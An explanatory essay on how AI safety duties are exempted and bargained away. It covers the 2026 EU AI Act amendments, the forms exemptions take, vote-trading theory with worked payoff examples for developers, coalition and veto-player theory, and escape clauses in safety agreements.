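# How AI safety obligations are exempted, traded and bargained away

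## What a safety exemption is and how one is exchanged

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They removed machinery from the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems and left it to the rules on machine safety. In the same package, they banned "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

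The machinery provision is an exemption, or carve-out, which is a written rule that frees a class of actors, models, sectors or uses from a safety obligation that would otherwise bind them. Exemptions often come out of negotiation. In an exception trade, one party accepts another's exemption in return for an exemption of its own or some other concession.

"Exception trading" is a descriptive label, used here because a single bargain over AI safety can involve several arrangements that scholars name separately. Political scientists and economists call it logrolling, or vote trading, when a legislator supports a colleague's proposal in exchange for support on a different matter. They call it a package deal when negotiators settle several matters in one text that everyone must accept or reject as a whole. A side payment is compensation, in money or in kind, from outside the matter in dispute.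 Treaty scholars use the term escape clause for a provision that lets a member temporarily suspend a duty under stated conditions.

### The forms an exemption takes

Exemptions from legal obligations are common. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, counted words across US federal law and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They think the true share is higher, because the sources they studied seldom include agencies' individual decisions to excuse someone.

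Their study separates "carveouts", which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category, from "dispensations", which officials grant case by case once the rule exists. A dispensation is commonly called a waiver, and it excuses a particular case from an obligation that stays in force. Usage varies, though. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), reserves "waiver" for relief that Congress has expressly authorised an agency to give, and "exemption" for relief that Congress has authorised only implicitly.

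Seven forms matter for AI. Several of the examples come from the AI Act or from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the amendments.

| Form | What it does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size or compute threshold | Binds only firms or models above a set size | The AI Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations |
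| Excluded sector or use | Leaves a field of activity outside the duty | The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes |
| Delay | Moves the date on which a duty starts | The EU put back its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Waiver | Excuses one case and leaves the rule standing | A national authority in the EU may let a particular high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security |
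| Competitor clause | Lets a company relax its own policy if rivals do not observe a comparable duty | OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Escape clause | Lets a member of an agreement suspend a duty for a time | Hypothetically, a treaty halting large training runs could let a state resume them for ninety days in a declared emergency |
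| Safe harbour | Treats compliance with one regime as compliance with another, or as protection from liability | In the EU, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, as far as the two overlap |

These forms overlap. Coglianese and colleagues cite an old state law that exempted "all" cities with more than 165,000 and fewer than 166,000 inhabitants. The law described a category of cities but in effect favoured one. A compute threshold can likewise favour one company if legislators set it just above that company's largest model.

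A delay can also keep exempting products after it ends. Under the European Union's amended rules, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change. The sixteen-month delay therefore gives providers more time to qualify products for relief that has no fixed end.

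Some exemptions are written into definitions, so a search for the word "exempt" would miss them. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a US rule that forbids hospital staff to flush unused medicines down the drain. It applies only to drugs that count as "hazardous waste", and most drugs do not, so most flushing continues. The EU amendments contain a similar exemption. AI in a regulated product can fall under the high-risk rules when it serves as a "safety component", but the new definition of that term leaves out functions that only assist users or optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

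Competitor clauses and escape clauses also make it difficult to settle who decides whether the condition has been met. In a treaty, the other members can at least dispute the claim. Under a competitor clause, the company that wants relief usually also decides whether its rivals have triggered the clause.

### Who bargains, and with what

Inside a company, teams bargain with each other. A safety team can approve a launch or delay it, and a product team can offer staff, computing time or a later date for another release in return for approval.

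The main thing companies can offer one another is participation in a safety agreement. A frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) gains little from a burdensome promise if its rivals stay out, so it may accept a weaker clause to get them to sign. Developers also hold information that rivals and governments want, such as test results and accident reports.

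Legislators can trade votes, and regulators can trade legal protection, such as a safe harbour, a quick approval or a promise not to enforce. In return, regulators may want something they could not simply order. Coglianese and colleagues note that an agency can lift some obligations in exchange for a firm's acceptance of others that the agency had no power to impose. The regulator is one of the traders in this kind of exception trade, so an exemption is not always a win for industry. *Government by Waiver*, an opinion essay in National Affairs, warns that a firm whose survival depends on officials' favour can hardly resist them when they abuse their power.

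Deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, can offer developers their business. A large buyer, including a government, can make a contract conditional on the developer keeping or removing a safeguard. States control access to their markets. In negotiations with other states, they can also offer to join an agreement or threaten to stay out.

Some of the people a weakened safety duty puts at risk usually have no say in the bargain. If an accident follows, much of the harm may fall on them, though they gained nothing from the trade. Economists call this an external cost, and it is the main reason the parties' consent does not show that a trade was good.

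### What counts as a trade

A trade requires two concessions on different matters, each conditional on the other, so two changes in the same text are not necessarily a trade.

A concession is a term that a party accepts only to get the rest of the deal, so a provision that both sides wanted from the start doesn't count. In a trade, the concessions must also be on different matters, which distinguishes it from an ordinary compromise. Suppose one group of legislators wants to require safety tests for models above 10^25 operations, and another prefers a threshold of 10^27. Settling on 10^26 would be a compromise. It would be a trade if the second group accepted 10^25 because the first agreed to delay new liability rules by two years.

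Dependence is hard to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, a study of railway bills in the British Parliament of the 1840s, define a logroll by the same feature, that what each actor gets depends on the cooperation of the others. They also explain why outsiders find logrolls difficult to detect. A vote may reflect a trade or the voter's honest opinion. The return favor may come much later, on a bill that does not yet exist. And one bill often contains many issues, so it is unclear which one a member was voting for.

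Evidence that one concession depended on another therefore varies in strength, and cases need to be sorted by that strength before anyone draws conclusions from them. A trade is documented if the participants say that one concession was made in return for the other, or if the drafts show it. It is inferred if timing and interests suggest a link that nobody has confirmed. If a party wins relief and gives nothing visible in return, the case should be called an unreciprocated exemption. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the 2005 "Halliburton loophole", in which Congress exempted hydraulic fracturing from parts of US drinking-water law. Gas producers had lobbied for the exemption, and nobody had found the fluids safe to drink. Some legislators may have received something for their support, but industry pressure is not in itself evidence of a second concession.

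Even documentary evidence of a trade needs careful reading, because legislators who vote against their own voters' interests have good reason to keep quiet about it, and a negotiator who lost on the main point has reason to claim that they got something in return. Statements made before the outcome was known, or by both sides of the bargain, are better evidence than one side's later claim of success.

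Under the right conditions, researchers can make a strong inference that votes were traded. In the 1840s Parliament sent railway bills to small subcommittees and barred members from judging any line in which they or their constituents had an interest. The member for Yorkshire might rule on a Cornish railway while the member for Cornwall ruled on a Yorkshire one, so each could help the other. Members' interests were fixed before anyone knew the assignments, so members could not have arranged those interests in order to trade. This let Esteves and Geisler Mesevage compare members who were in a position to help each other with those who were not. They attribute nearly a quarter of the approved railway bills to logrolling.

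Researchers studying the US Congress have had far more votes to analyze, but under rules that make trades harder to detect. Stratmann's *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (1992) accounted for unobserved ideology as well as vote trading, and found trading coalitions on some votes but not others. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) inferred a network of traders from more than nine million votes over forty years, and found more logrolling in the Senate than in the House. The working paper *Logrolling in Congress* used personal ties from legislators' school years, and found that connected members tended to vote together, to a degree that depended on how much a bill mattered to their own agendas. These statistical patterns are decent evidence that vote trading happens, but much weaker evidence that any particular pair of provisions was traded.

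Bargains over AI leave little evidence of this kind. The final text of an EU law usually comes out of a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission, with no roll-call vote on each clause. Company policies leave even less evidence. For most AI cases, the evidence consists of what participants said, what the drafts contained and who wanted what, so the strongest verdict it supports will often be "inferred".

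The evidence that the May 2026 package was an exchange is weak. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) describes a kind of exchange inside the Parliament, in which the left used its political capital on the nudifier ban and gave ground to the right on industry. But it also reports that the left was betting that the member states and the Commission would block the industrial exemptions anyway, which falls short of agreeing to them in return for the ban. The evidence for an exchange between the institutions is weaker still, because Parliament and Council both already supported a ban and differed over its scope, according to Mondaq's *Provisional Agreement Reached On AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026). In the announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the Parliament's two lead negotiators each praised a different half of the deal, and neither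 described one half as given in return for the other.

### Exemptions without a bargain

Many exemptions can be explained without a trade. A general rule will fit some cases badly, and an emergency can make compliance impossible; ACUS considers both proper grounds for relief. A third ground is that a firm can achieve the rule's purpose another way. For instance, US aviation officials excuse drone operators from particular rules if they show that their own method is just as safe.

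Two grounds for exemption come up often in AI, and one is the burden on small firms. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. It originally allowed only the smallest companies to use a simplified version, but the European Union has now opened that version to all small and medium-sized ones. Paperwork that a large manufacturer hardly notices can occupy a good part of a start-up's staff. But a company of twenty people can still build a system that does serious harm, so a small-firm exemption is safest where it simplifies the procedure and keeps the substantive protection.

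The other ground for an exemption is duplication. The amendments allow the Commission to limit certain AI Act duties for products such as medical devices and toys, provided that the law for that product gives equal or better protection and that overall protection does not fall. The machinery exemption rests on similar reasoning, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Whether the exemption moves a duty to another law or removes it will depend on how strong those requirements are, which cannot be determined from the 2026 text.

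An outsider can still look for signs that an exemption was granted on its merits. ACUS recommends that agencies treat similar parties alike, announce how long relief will last and explain their decisions in writing. It also says that a long run of similar waivers is a reason to revise the rule. If relief fails on all of these counts, an outsider has reason to suspect that it was given in exchange for something.

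An exemption granted in good faith can still cause harm. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from water-pollution requirements. An official later explained that the agency had not thought this area important at the time, and nothing in Coglianese and colleagues' account suggests a bargain. Ships went on emptying ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, which brought in the zebra mussels that now clog drainage pipes there and cause millions of dollars of damage a year.

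## Vote trading in theory: when exchanges help and when they leave everyone worse off

When an exemption comes out of a bargain, at least two parties wanted the deal, but economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such deals are good for the whole group. Much of the argument rests on simple arithmetic about who gains, who loses and how many members trade.

### The case for trading

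A majority vote gives every voter equal weight, however much each one cares about the outcome. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), compares a man who passionately opposes a measure with one who mildly favours it. If the opponent could offer the other man something for his vote, both would be better off in their own judgment.

AI legislation offers many opportunities for such exchanges. Suppose one legislator represents a district with many medical-device makers. She cares a lot about how a safety law treats their products and very little about its rules for chatbots, while a colleague has the opposite priorities. If they vote for each other's amendments, each gets something important by conceding something minor. Trading can also make a law stricter, since a small group that cares intensely about safety testing can win it by conceding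 on issues it cares less about.

Buchanan and Tullock add that trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, because a majority that cares as much can match any offer. Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. A national referendum might conceivably pass it with many lukewarm votes, but Congress never would, because the Southern Democrats would promise support on other measures in exchange for votes against it.

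Their own model of trading has a worse outcome. A hundred farmers in a township pay for local roads through a property tax, and each road serves four or five of them. If the township voted on each road separately, it would repair none, since nearly everyone would be paying for a road they never use. So each farmer gets the fifty other votes he needs to repair his road in exchange for supporting repairs to those farmers' roads.

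Each farmer weighs the benefit of his own road against his share of the tax for every road in his bargain. The bargain looks cheap to him because the 49 taxpayers outside it also contribute. But other farmers strike bargains that exclude him, and he pays towards those too. As a result, the township maintains every road to a higher standard than makes sense even for the farmers who live along it. A farmer who refuses to trade does worse still, because he pays the tax and his road stays broken.

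Buchanan and Tullock expected the same of taxation, with general taxes set too high and "riddled with special exemptions". The model applies whenever a measure's benefits are more concentrated than its costs. Safety exemptions usually meet that condition, since one company saves the cost of compliance while the added risk falls on everyone its product can reach.

Compensation can prevent some of the waste. A later chapter by the same authors, *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, describes three people who each hold a third of a fixed sum. Two of them can vote to spend all of it on a project that returns only five-sixths of its cost, and split the proceeds. Each then has 5/12, up from 1/3, and the third person has nothing. But the third person loses 1/3 while the other two together gain only 1/6, so he could pay them an amount in between to drop the project, and all three would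 be better off than if it went ahead. This works only when the losers can take part in the bargaining and have something to offer, which rules out most of the people a safety exemption puts at risk.

### The paradox

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) pointed out that a trade helps the traders but can impose an external cost on members who take no part. They thought occasional trading was probably good for the group. But when all members trade, they can all end up worse off than if none had.

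Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, retell their example trade by trade. Three voters face six proposals, all of which would pass without trading and give each voter a payoff of 2. Voters 2 and 3 swap votes so that each can defeat a proposal they strongly dislike. This raises their payoffs to 4 each and lowers voter 1's to −4. Voter 1 then makes a similar swap with voter 2, and another with voter 3. Each swap benefits the two voters who make it, but after the third, all six proposals have failed and every voter has a payoff of 0 instead of 2.

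Riker and Brams had in mind the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's study of US tariff law. In his account, legislators set out to protect a few deserving industries but protected so many that the policy no longer made sense. Exemptions from a safety rule could multiply in the same way.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, run a joint safety standard and decide by majority vote who gets an exemption from parts of it. Each wants two exemptions. For each exemption granted, the holder gains 3 and each of the other two loses 2, say because an accident at one company damages trust in them all. Without vote trading, every request fails by two to one.

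Each pair of developers then agrees on one swap. In the first, A backs one of B's requests, and B backs one of A's. A gains 3 from its own exemption and loses 2 from B's, which leaves it at +1, and B does equally well. C loses 2 from each exemption and falls to −4. The table shows the payoffs as the other pairs make their swaps.

| Swaps made | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
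| A with B, and A with C | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

At the end, each developer gains 6 from its own two exemptions and loses 8 from the four held by the others. All three would have been better off with no exemptions.

Refusing to trade doesn't help a developer. If B and C each trade with A but not with each other, both end at −3. A developer that refuses both of its swaps while the other two developers trade with each other ends at −4, the lowest figure in the table. Whatever the others do, each swap adds 1 to each trader's payoff and takes 4 from the third developer's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice, once everyone makes it, leaves them all worse off than if they had all held back.

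If the value of an exemption rises to 5 and the cost stays at 2, a single swap gives each trader +3, and the third developer still falls to −4. After all three swaps, each developer has gained 10 and lost 8, for a net of +2. A developer that refused one swap would end at −1, and one that refused both would end at −4. The developers have the same reason to trade as before, but this time trading leaves them all better off. An observer who sees companies swapping exemptions can therefore infer that each swap helped the pair that made it, but not whether the members as a whole gained.

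### The general conditions

If a group has n members, an exemption might be worth b to its holder and impose a loss of c on each other member. Two members who trade support for each other's exemptions each gain b − c, so a pair that can get both exemptions passed will trade when b > c. If every member ends up with k exemptions, each gains kb from its own and loses k(n − 1)c from everyone else's. The net result for each member is k × [b − (n − 1)c], which is positive only when b > (n − 1)c.

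Members make trades that hurt them all whenever the benefit b is between the cost c and (n − 1)c. In the worked example, that range is 2 to 4, so a benefit of 3 left everyone worse off and a benefit of 5 did not. With eleven members and the same cost, the range would be 2 to 20.

That calculation assumes that two votes are enough. Riker and Brams saw that a trade can benefit the traders only if each gives up a pivotal vote, meaning one that changes a result. In a group of three, any two votes make a majority. In a larger group, a pair can trade on its own only if each request is already one vote short of a majority. If nobody else supports an exemption, its holder needs (n − 1)/2 partners and must back an exemption for each of them. Trading then begins only when b exceeds (n − 1)c/2, half the total loss to the other members. For eleven members, the dangerous range shrinks to between 10 and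 20. Some danger remains because members of a bare majority, like the farmers, count only about half the losses.

All of this concerns the members. If each exemption also costs outsiders e, society as a whole gains only when b > (n − 1)c + e. Suppose that in the second version of the example, where b is 5, each exemption costs outsiders 2. The six exemptions earn the three developers 6 between them and cost outsiders 12. Every developer is content with the bargain, and society is 6 worse off. (This comparison needs a common scale for one party's profit and another's risk, which is a large assumption.)

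A vote on the whole package can protect members from their own trades. When b is 3, the package of six exemptions would leave each developer 2 worse off, so all three would reject it. But the outcome depends a lot on who draws up the packages. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia for a case with the same values, 3 and −2, and one request per member. A chair who wants every request to pass can split each one in half and offer three bills, each combining half of one member's request with half of another's. Each bill gives its two beneficiaries 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, so it passes by two votes to one. Once all three bills have passed, every member has a net loss of 1.

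### When everyone must consent

A unanimity rule seems the obvious remedy, because any member who stands to lose can refuse. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only the time and effort needed to reach decisions can justify requiring less than unanimity. If agreement took no time or effort, and members could compensate one another, they would have no reason to accept a weaker rule.

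Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, a reply to Riker and Brams, found that unanimity creates its own version of the paradox. Members make trades that hurt the group under majority rule, but under unanimity they fail to make trades that would help it, and the member who does not trade benefits.

Suppose each of the three developers now wants one exemption worth 5, every exemption needs all three votes, and the developers vote on each request separately. If everyone consents to everything, each gains 5 from its own exemption and loses 4 from the other two, ending at +1. But if C refuses its consent to the others while A and B give theirs, only C's exemption passes, so C gets +5 and A and B get −2 each. All three have the same incentive to refuse, and if they all do, nothing passes and they stay at 0.

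A single vote on all three exemptions would remove the temptation, because C could not then take its own exemption and block the others. Uslaner and Davis also thought that legislators who deal with each other repeatedly should learn to make the trades that help everyone. But unanimity makes every member a veto player, whose consent is needed before anything can pass, and Uslaner and Davis expected the effort of reaching a decision to be a more serious problem than under majority rule. Unanimity among members also does not protect non-members, so it leaves e unchanged.

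### Cycles and stability

Even a profitable majority bargain may not last, because any majority can lose members to a better offer. In the township, any 51 farmers could combine to exploit the other 49, but the 49 could then win over two of the 51 by promising them excellent roads.

The table of payoffs contains a cycle of this kind. A and B prefer the second row to the first, A and C prefer the third to the second, and B and C prefer the fourth to the third. But all three developers prefer the first row to the fourth, which completes the cycle. Political scientists call this a majority cycle, or the paradox of voting. Whatever the group chooses, some majority would prefer something else. Cycles also arise when exemptions are worth 5. All three developers then gain from the full set of swaps, but A and B would each get 3 instead of 2 if they could keep their own deal and cancel C's.

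In the 1970s scholars disagreed about how closely vote trading and voting cycles are linked. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, held that voters have reason to trade if and only if there is a cycle. Peter Bernholz answered that neither implies the other.

Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, attributed much of the dispute to terminology. He used "logrolling" for a deal backed by a majority large enough to impose its result whatever the others do. He used "vote trading" for a deal among voters who may be fewer than a majority, and who succeed only because everyone else keeps voting as before. If the bills are yes-or-no questions and nobody's view of one bill depends on the fate of another, an opportunity for logrolling always implies a cycle, but an opportunity for a minority to trade does not always imply one. The distinction disappears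 in a group of three, because any two traders are a majority. Koehler had proved the equivalence for three voters and two bills, and Miller produced counterexamples for larger groups. He also found that one of Bernholz's counterexamples worked only if voters' preferences on one bill depended on another and they voted without thinking ahead.

Casella and Macé credit the explanation for this link to a 1967 article by R. E. Park. Without trading, each bill goes the way a majority wants. Any other combination of results has at least one bill going against the majority, and a majority would prefer the same combination with that bill reversed. So the no-trade result is the only one that could beat every alternative in a majority vote. If a majority coalition prefers some other combination to it, then no combination beats all the others, and there is a cycle.

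Vote trading can stop even when preferences cycle. Ferejohn complained in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading* (1974) that writers on the subject had many examples, few general theorems and little agreement on definitions. Casella and Palfrey have since supplied some theorems in *Trading Votes for Votes* (2018). They treat votes as physical ballots, each valid for only one proposal, that voters can trade away permanently. In their model, voters accept any trade that would improve the result for them if the vote were held immediately afterwards.

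On those assumptions, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, one from which no permitted group can gain by trading further. If voters trade only in pairs, and swap no votes that leave the result unchanged, every sequence ends in one. To see why, multiply the number of ballots a voter holds on each proposal by how much she cares about it, and add up the results. When each proposal hangs on a single vote, every pairwise swap raises this score for both traders, because each gives up a ballot on something that matters less for a ballot on something that matters more. The number of ballots is fixed, so the score has a ceiling and the trading must stop. (Where a proposal passes or fails by a wider margin, a score can fall, but only a limited number of times.)

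A stable result can still be a bad one. The three developers end at −2 each, and no pair can improve on that by trading again. Casella and Palfrey show that a stable result is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing, only if the whole group can also trade together. The developers could then cancel all six exemptions and return to 0. But at 0 the first pair again gains by trading, so this sequence of trades repeats. The theorem guarantees only that some other sequence reaches a stable result.

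Stability also depends on vote transfers being permanent. A and B, now at −2 each, would like to vote down C's exemptions and go back to +1, but they can't because C holds the votes they gave it. If they had merely promised their votes, they could break the promise and the cycle would start again.

### How far the models fit AI bargains

Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes for votes improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong and usually special assumptions. Bargains over AI safety differ from the models in several ways, some of which make harmful trades less likely.

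The assumption of equal voting power may not hold in AI safety negotiations. Developers negotiating a joint commitment may have no formal votes, and a government or a dominant company may be able to block an agreement alone. Casella and Palfrey's first theorem holds for any starting distribution of votes, but they left voting rules with veto players to later work. A veto for C would stop A and B from trading at C's expense.

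Differences in size can also prevent trades. Suppose A is so large that an exemption for it costs each rival 4, while a rival's exemption still costs each of the others 2. If an exemption is worth 3 to whoever receives it, B would lose 1 on a one-for-one swap with A. If B asks for two exemptions in return, A gains 3 and loses 4, so that deal fails too. If an exemption is worth 5, the one-for-one swap goes ahead and C loses 6, more than it would lose if A were the same size as its rivals.

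Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. A voter in the model hands over a ballot, but a developer can only promise a rival how it will act in future. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden in which repeated voting substitutes for enforcement. Members vote repeatedly on each other's proposals, and patient members keep their word because anyone who breaks it can expect others to vote down their later proposals. That could work among member states that meet every month, but it is less reliable between companies racing towards a product that each believes will decide the market. Even in a laboratory test where trades were binding, Casella and Palfrey found that some people hoarded votes on the matters they valued most, perhaps to guard against later trades by others.

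The parties can avoid the problem by writing both concessions into one text that takes effect at once. Bargains are more likely to fail when one side performs later.

The models also treat each exemption's value and cost as fixed, whatever else passes, but exemptions from safety duties can interact. Releasing an AI model without outside testing is more dangerous if the developer is also exempt from reporting accidents. An exemption that saves a company six months is worth most when its rivals have to wait. Suppose such an exemption is worth 5 to a developer that holds it alone and 3 once everyone has one. Each developer would enter the swaps expecting a comfortable gain, but all three would end at −2.

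Uncertainty about the harm to outsiders is harder to deal with, because whether an exemption benefits society can depend on very small probabilities. In the version where an exemption is worth 5 to one developer and does 4 of harm to the other two combined, the developers gain 1 overall. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 of harm to outsiders on the same scale, the exemption is worth granting only if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than one in a thousand. Nobody can estimate the effect of a single testing exemption that precisely, so people who agree about everything else in the bargain can still disagree about whether it is worth making.

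## Why coalitions grant exemptions to win or keep members

The developers in those models already belong to a group and swap exemptions with each other. A coalition can also grant an exemption to attract someone who would otherwise refuse to join, or to keep a member who is about to leave.

Suppose four developers could each cut the risk from their models by 20 units. Three of them sign an agreement to do so. The fourth will sign only if it gets an exemption that lets it cut only 8.

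| Agreement | Total cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Three members, no exemption | 60 |
| Fourth joins with the exemption | 68 |
| One other member gets it too | 56 |
| Two others get it | 44 |
| All four have it | 32 |

The exemption adds 8 to the total when the fourth developer joins, but each other member that also obtains it takes away 12, so a single imitator leaves the group worse off than if the fourth developer had stayed out. If either all three of the other members will demand the same terms or none will, the exemption is worth granting only when the chance that they do is below about 22%. A milder exemption is less risky. If the fourth developer made a cut of 12, the total would be 72, and it would still be 64 with one imitator.

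Whether the group can limit an exemption to one member depends a lot on why it granted the exemption. If the fourth developer's models run in hospital equipment that must be recertified after every change, the agreement can give that as the reason, and the other members can't claim to be in the same position. But if the developer got its exemption just by threatening to stay out, any other member can make the same threat.

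The fourth developer may also be bluffing. If it is more than 40% likely to sign in full after a refusal, refusing is the better gamble.

### Enough votes to win

A legislative coalition needs only enough votes to pass a rule, because the rule will also bind people outside the coalition. William Riker built *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) on this point. He argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", since extra members want a share of the winnings but add nothing to them. A coalition of this size is called a minimum winning coalition.

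Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, retells Riker's example of the presidential election that the US House decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, so a candidate needed 13 to win. In Riker's reconstruction, John Quincy Adams had nine states, Andrew Jackson seven, and Henry Clay and William Crawford four each. Adams needed either Clay or Crawford but not both. Clay joined him and became Secretary of State.

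That office was a side payment. Riker also counted promises about policy as side payments, so an exemption can be one too. On his account, a coalition leader should give exemptions only to members whose votes are still needed to secure a majority.

Leaders rarely know exactly how many votes they have, though. Riker imagined a body of 101 members in which two rival blocs hold 48 votes each and five members are uncommitted. Either bloc can win by recruiting three of the five, but a leader who can't be sure who will accept is safer making offers to four or five. Riker concluded that coalitions grow larger as information gets worse. If leaders offer exemptions to win these votes, the law will contain more exemptions than it needed to pass.

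Riker's argument has some serious gaps. Damiani points out that Riker never explained why a leader should make a fourth offer when three better ones might be enough, so the theory doesn't settle whether uncertainty produces more exemptions or more generous ones. Riker's proof of the size principle was largely verbal and not fully general. The principle is also hard to test, because anyone who finds an oversized coalition can attribute its size to poor information.

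Riker's principle assumes that one side wins what the other loses, which fits a contest for office better than it fits AI safety. In a voluntary agreement among developers, an extra member reduces risk further, so the others have reason to want everyone in. The principle is more useful for explaining which legislators get concessions when a safety bill is a few votes short.

### Members who can block

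Sometimes a coalition needs the consent of every veto player, so it can't choose whom to recruit. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argued that less change is possible when there are more veto players and when their positions are further apart.

Suppose three governments, A, B and C, must all consent to a new AI law. The current law scores 20 on a scale of strictness. A would like 80, B would like 60 and C would like 30, and each accepts any proposal closer to its ideal than the current law is. C will accept nothing above 40, so the new law can't be stricter than that.

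Adding a fourth government that would like 45 makes no difference, because it accepts everything C accepts. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed" by the others. But a government that would like 10 would block any increase. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a law will be to pass, unless one also knows what the veto holders want.

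An exemption can break this kind of deadlock. Suppose C prefers 30 only because of its medical-device industry and would like 60 for all other AI. If the law exempts medical devices, C will accept anything up to 100 for the rest, so the three governments can agree on 60 while medical devices stay at 20. The law for everything else is then stricter than C would have allowed without the exemption, but whether the bargain is good depends on how much of the risk comes from medical devices.

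Tsebelis's theory concerns how much change is possible. If veto players can also bargain over concessions, it explains why they can demand something in return for their consent. Suppose a law is worth 10 to A and B together, and C can veto it. C can demand concessions that reduce that value by any amount less than 10, and A and B will still prefer the deal to having no law. If two governments hold vetoes and each insists on concessions worth 6, the law fails even though everyone could have gained from it. A government known to want the law for its own sake has less bargaining power, since blocking the law would hurt it too.

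Voting rules change how much each member can demand in return for its support. Tsebelis gives the example of the Single European Act of 1987, which brought qualified majority voting to the Council of Ministers, where any government had in practice been able to block a measure. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. A government that the others can outvote still has some influence, but it can't hold up a law for the sake of one industry.

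Vetoes also protect exemptions once they are in force, because the government that asked for an exemption can block its repeal. An expiry date avoids this problem by making the exemption lapse unless everyone agrees to renew it.

### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

A group can weaken the duty for everybody instead of exempting one reluctant member. Treaty scholars have studied this choice for decades, since no state has to join a treaty.

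Earlier research had found that states mostly keep their treaty commitments, even where enforcement is weak. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this finding but argued that states often comply because the treaties they wrote required little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and concluded that good compliance with shallow treaties is no evidence that states would comply with a deep one without enforcement.

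Their measure also changes the calculation for the four developers. If the fourth developer would have cut its risk by 8 anyway, the total would have been 68 without its signature. The exemption then adds only a signature, yet still gives the other three a precedent. A group considering an exemption needs to know how much the applicant would cut its risk outside the agreement, and the applicant has a strong incentive to understate this.

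Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, repeats an example from Downs and colleagues of an environmental plan for the Mediterranean that won consensus by dropping any meaningful restrictions. But Bernauer also describes a more hopeful view, that states can adjust a treaty's design to avoid choosing between demanding terms that many of them break and shallow terms that they keep. An exemption for one member is such an adjustment, because it makes the terms shallow for that member and keeps them demanding for the rest.

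The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would either include many countries and require little of them, or require a lot of only a few. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate negotiations have since proved him right. Each country benefits from its own emissions while all countries share the damage, so each would prefer that the others make the cuts.

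In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett shows that countries will often do better with a treaty that all of them join, even though full membership limits how much the treaty can require of each. This result depends on relaxing the usual assumption about how rationally countries behave. When 195 states reached consensus on the Paris climate agreement, Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether they had agreed only because it required so little.

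A common duty on all four developers must require more than 15 units from each to outperform the three-member agreement, and more than 17 to outperform a well-confined exemption. The fourth developer will accept no more than 8, and a common duty at that level achieves 32. In this case the group should grant the exemption if it can confine it, and otherwise go ahead without the fourth developer.

### Paying for temporary relief

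A company may also hesitate to join because it doesn't know what the duty will cost in a bad year. Governments face a similar problem in trade agreements, where they promise low tariffs without knowing how hard their own industries will later press them for protection. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that an escape clause makes such agreements easier to sign and keep, but only if using it is costly.

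Suppose a safety agreement is worth 3.5 a quarter to a developer, even though other members sometimes use the exemption clause. Complying usually costs the developer 2, but in one quarter out of ten a problem such as a shortage of computing power raises the cost to 22. The average cost is therefore 4, so the developer won't sign if it expects to comply every quarter. It might sign and plan to violate the agreement in the first bad quarter, but the other members can foresee that.

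Suppose the agreement also has a clause that suspends the duty for one quarter in return for a fee of 5, paid to the other members. The developer complies in normal quarters, when compliance costs 2, and pays the fee in bad quarters, when compliance would cost 22. Its average cost falls to 2.3 a quarter, which makes the agreement worth signing. Staying in is then worth an average of 1.2 a quarter, so a developer that looks at least five quarters ahead will pay the fee rather than leave.

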